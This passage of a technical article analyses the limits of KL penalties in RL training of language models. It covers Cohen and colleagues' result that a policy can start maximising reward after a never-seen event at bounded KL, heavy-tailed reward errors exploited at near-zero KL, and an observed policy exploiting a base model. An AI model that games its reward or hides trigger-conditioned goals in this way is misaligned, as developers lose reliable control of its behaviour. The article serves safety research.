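A KL penalty is only as safe as its reference. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference that has learned to imitate people its developers trust. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because its data can't rule the action out. If the policy copies the imitator exactly, its KL from the reference is zero. The KL from the trusted people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But the KL from the policy to the trusted people is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action they never would, so two small KLs don't guarantee that the third is small.

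Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced its training data and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that fits the data can be given an extra instruction to start maximising reward once some new kind of event occurs. Both versions fit the data equally well because the event has never happened. If the instruction takes Δ bits to write, the imitator gives the second version at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. A policy that starts maximising reward when the event happens then has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from the reference. For a 20-bit instruction, the limit is 13.9 nats.

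This limit covers all of the policy's later actions, however many there are. After a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator assigns a higher probability to more of them, so later ones add little KL. More training data hardly raises the safe KL budget. The budget grows only as the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

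The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not produce them, and real language models only roughly resemble the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B. The base model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and note that it doesn't test their claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple.

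They do not recommend replacing KL with total variation. A total variation limit of 1% would let a policy do anything 1% of the time, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted people. KL would at least be infinite if the policy could take an action that the reference never takes. They instead propose a reference that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute it in practice.

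### Rare errors with huge rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a problem that does not depend on how the reference was made. They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. Very large errors are then unusually common, because their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

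Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference. A policy can raise this probability to $10/t$ and otherwise follow the reference, which adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward. With $t=1{,}000$, the policy produces such errors 1% of the time and its KL is 0.08 nats; with $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the figures are 0.001% and 0.00015 nats. As $t$ grows, the KL approaches zero, but the reward gain does not shrink and the true quality stays about the same. No positive β prevents this if the errors have no upper limit.

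If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL allows only a small gain in average reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if light-tailed errors are independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit. They think this independence probably fails in practice.

Their tests suggest that existing reward models are light-tailed. They found little sign of heavy tails in two such models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a Llama model. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models would overrate. A policy that wrote the best such string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in reward, but its KL divergence from the original model would be 13.35 nats, because the original model almost never writes that string.

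A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail score, rules out this failure, but the policy can still exploit a faulty checker. Kwa and colleagues also point out that high-reward policies can have high KL as well as near-zero KL, and that training may be more likely to find the ones with high KL.

### Penalising where actions lead

Another criticism is that KL compares actions when it should compare their consequences. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) show that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and propose instead comparing how often the two policies visit each state of the environment. Kwa and colleagues reply that, with heavy-tailed rewards, KL has the same weakness when it compares states.

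For a language model that only writes text, the distinction mostly disappears, because the final state is the complete response and the sequence-level KL already compares complete responses. The distinction matters more for an agent that acts many times. If an agent's actions differ from the reference's by 0.001 nats each, the average looks negligible, but 10,000 actions add up to 10 nats and can lead to very different states. The sum over actions is an upper bound on the KL between the distributions of states at any given time, by the same data-processing argument as for images, but the average can be smaller than that KL. A summed penalty therefore addresses part of the criticism, but it still treats harmless and harmful states alike.

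### Comparing two settings

To check whether two penalties are equally cautious, a developer can start by plotting reward against total KL for each. This requires training with each penalty at several coefficients, ideally with several random seeds, and measuring reward and KL on the same prompts. KL must be defined the same way for both penalties, for example as the reverse KL summed over whole responses sampled from the trained policy. For image generators, the number of denoising steps and the noise schedule also need to match, because the path KL depends on them.

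Brown and colleagues drew such curves for KLQ and PPO. The two curves nearly coincided, and the remaining differences looked like noise, but the language model judge mentioned earlier still preferred KLQ's responses. The confidence intervals were wide even at the 80% level, so this is weak evidence that KLQ is better. It does show how two policies can match on both axes and still differ in ways that the reward model doesn't measure.

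The vertical axis should therefore show a reward that the policy was not trained on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. A plot of the training reward would have made the penalty look like an improvement.

Each of the other figures fills a different gap.

| Figure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Held-out reward at equal total KL | Qualities that the held-out reward does not score |
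| Total KL per response | Where the deviation occurs and whether it does harm |
| Average KL per token | A single large deviation, and the effect of response length |
| Largest token-level KL | Many small deviations, and prefixes that the sample does not include |
| Behaviour on held-out tests | Behaviour that the tests do not trigger |

The two policies at the start of this section have the same total and average KL, but their largest token-level KLs are 0.01 and 10 nats. Measuring the largest value requires the models' full next-token distributions, so K1 and K3 are not enough. Qi and colleagues describe an approximation that needs fewer resources. It keeps the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled token separate and groups the rest together. It never overestimates the divergence, but it can miss changes in how probability is divided among the grouped tokens.

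The largest value in a sample also grows with the size of the sample, so a fair comparison needs the same number of tokens from both settings. Even then, the samples may miss a rare prefix. A prefix that occurs once in 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. Recording which tokens have the highest KL is also useful because it lets a reader tell an odd greeting from a dangerous command, which can have the same KL.

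Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. If 1,000 responses contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Total KL can add some information. A policy 0.1 nats from the reference can raise a one-in-a-million failure to at most 1.2% of responses, and 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal a rate that high. At 0.01 nats, the highest possible rate is 0.16%, and 1,000 tests at that rate would show no failures about a fifth of the time. Both calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns situations that have never occurred, so a test set should also include prompts unlike those in training.
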